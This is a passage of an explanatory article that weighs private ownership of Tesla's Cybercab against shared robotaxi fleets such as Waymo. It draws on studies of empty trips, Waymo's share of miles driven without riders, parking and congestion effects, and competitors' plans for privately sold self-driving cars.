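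Heavy use also affects the target of two million. A taxi on the ten-hour schedule would reach 300,000 miles in less than three years. A factory that built 125,000 cars a year could then support a fleet of only about 357,000, because at that size all its output would replace worn-out cars. Keeping two million taxis working would take about 700,000 new cars a year.

### Trips without passengers

Researchers cannot yet observe many people who own a driverless car, so some have given people chauffeurs instead. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. They could ride along or send the driver on errands alone, as they might with a driverless car. Their cars' total mileage rose by 83 percent compared with ordinary weeks. They made more evening trips and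 traveled farther.

A later trial by some of the same researchers provided chauffeurs to 43 households in the Sacramento area for one or two weeks. Total mileage rose by 60 percent, and more than half of the increase came from trips with no household member aboard. The households also made 70 percent fewer trips by public transit and 38 percent fewer by bicycle.

These results may overstate what owners would do, because the service was free and temporary, which gave people a reason to fit in errands and outings while it lasted. But the Cybercab's pricing would encourage similar behavior, because the monthly fee doesn't depend on mileage and an extra mile costs the owner only about 3 cents in electricity. Tesla's rule that owners ride along when they lend the car would prevent some of these trips. If Tesla relaxed the rule to make the car more useful, the change would probably also add traffic.

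Shared fleets looked much more efficient than private cars in early simulations. *Operations of Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for the Austin, Texas, Market* (Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal, 2015) modeled trips within a 12-by-24-mile area of the city. Each shared car replaced about nine ordinary ones, and riders waited about a minute on average. Repositioning cars added about 8 percent to travel.

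Waymo's actual figures are far worse than that. For every 100 miles with a rider in California, its cars drove about 92 without one, or about 48 percent of the total. The empty share had been 41.1 percent a quarter earlier. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half in three months, while rides fell 3 percent. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing to enter new areas, and the earlier freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places. All three problems could ease as the service matures. The simulation also assumed plenty of riders close together, and a company has to attract them first.

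Based on the Sacramento result, a household that used to drive 100 miles would put 160 miles of traffic on the road if it switched entirely to its own driverless car. Making the same trips by robotaxi would produce 192 miles at Waymo's current share of empty miles. The comparison slightly favors private cars because the robotaxi figure comes from a fleet that is still expanding. It also assumes that robotaxi riders would otherwise have driven themselves, when some would have stayed at home or taken an Uber, which also drives empty between fares. Even so, a shared fleet would produce less traffic only if it kept its empty miles down and its riders, who pay for each trip, traveled less than owners who pay a flat fee.

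### Parking and congestion

Fleets have a clearer advantage when it comes to parking. A private Cybercab needs a space at home and somewhere else to park for most of the day. If one shared car replaces several private ones, a city needs far fewer spaces, though the company still needs depots and chargers.

Owners of driverless cars could also avoid paying for parking by sending the car to free parking farther away, sending it home or letting it circle until they need it. Adam Millard-Ball (2019) studied these choices in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, using a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco. He found that they could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centers. Slow driving uses little energy, so the congestion caused by circling cars would make circling cheaper for their owners.

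This effect would require many such cars, with owners free to send them off empty, so a pilot of a few Cybercabs in Austin will not cause congestion. Millard-Ball proposes charging for driving in congested areas, which would discourage empty trips by both private cars and taxis. Austin probably could not charge driverless cars alone, because Texas bars cities from regulating how those cars operate.

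### Other driverless cars for private buyers

Levin notes that the Cybercab would be the first car without a steering wheel or pedals on sale to the public. Other companies have announced plans to sell self-driving cars with manual controls.

In August 2025, Tensor, a California startup, presented a luxury Level 4 car with a steering wheel that folds away, and planned to begin deliveries in the second half of 2026. Lucid, which makes electric cars, said in October 2025 that it intended to sell Level 4 cars to private buyers, using technology from the chipmaker Nvidia. General Motors said the same month that it would let drivers take their eyes off the road in a Cadillac SUV from 2028, using a more limited system that would require the driver to remain available.

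Tesla could do something similar with its existing cars. Its AI chief, Elluswamy, has set an internal target of the second quarter of 2027 for an unsupervised version of Full Self-Driving, according to Potter. If Tesla meets it, a Model Y could drive itself where the software allows, and its owner could drive it everywhere else. The Model Y would then avoid the Cybercab's most serious drawback as a private car, although it costs more. Tesla would also have far more potential customers, since 1.74 million people had subscriptions to the supervised version at the end of September.

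### The case for each model

Private ownership suits people who travel a lot and need a car on hand. They can leave a stroller or tools in it, and they don't have to wait for a ride after a concert or deal with a mess left by the last passenger. They also pay for the vehicle themselves, which would let driverless cars spread to places where no company would station a fleet. The case for private ownership would be much stronger if the first owners used their Cybercabs for two hours a day or more and rarely needed rescue. Evidence from buyers outside the busiest parts of Austin would be especially useful, as would renewals after the novelty had worn off. High taxi fares would also favor ownership, because an owner who pays $1.64 a mile has little reason to switch to a taxi at $2.28.

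Fleets suit the much larger number of people who need a car for an hour a day or less. A company can use the same car for other riders during the rest of the day, and can inspect it, repair it and take it off the road as soon as a fault appears. Riders don't lose $29,990 if the service area changes or the technology becomes outdated. The case for fleets depends on fares falling toward the cost of running the cars. It would be stronger if Waymo cut the share of miles its cars drive empty back below 40 percent while keeping waits short in cities such as Orlando, and if Alphabet published figures showing that Waymo covers its costs in cities where it is well established.

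For now, the comparison favors fleets in busy cities, and Tesla's decision to keep most Cybercabs is consistent with that. The case for fleets is weakest where a taxi would find riders for fewer than four hours a day. A private driverless car could be cheaper in those areas, but the Cybercab can only drive where Tesla has opened a service area, and Tesla has the most reason to open one where it expects many riders.
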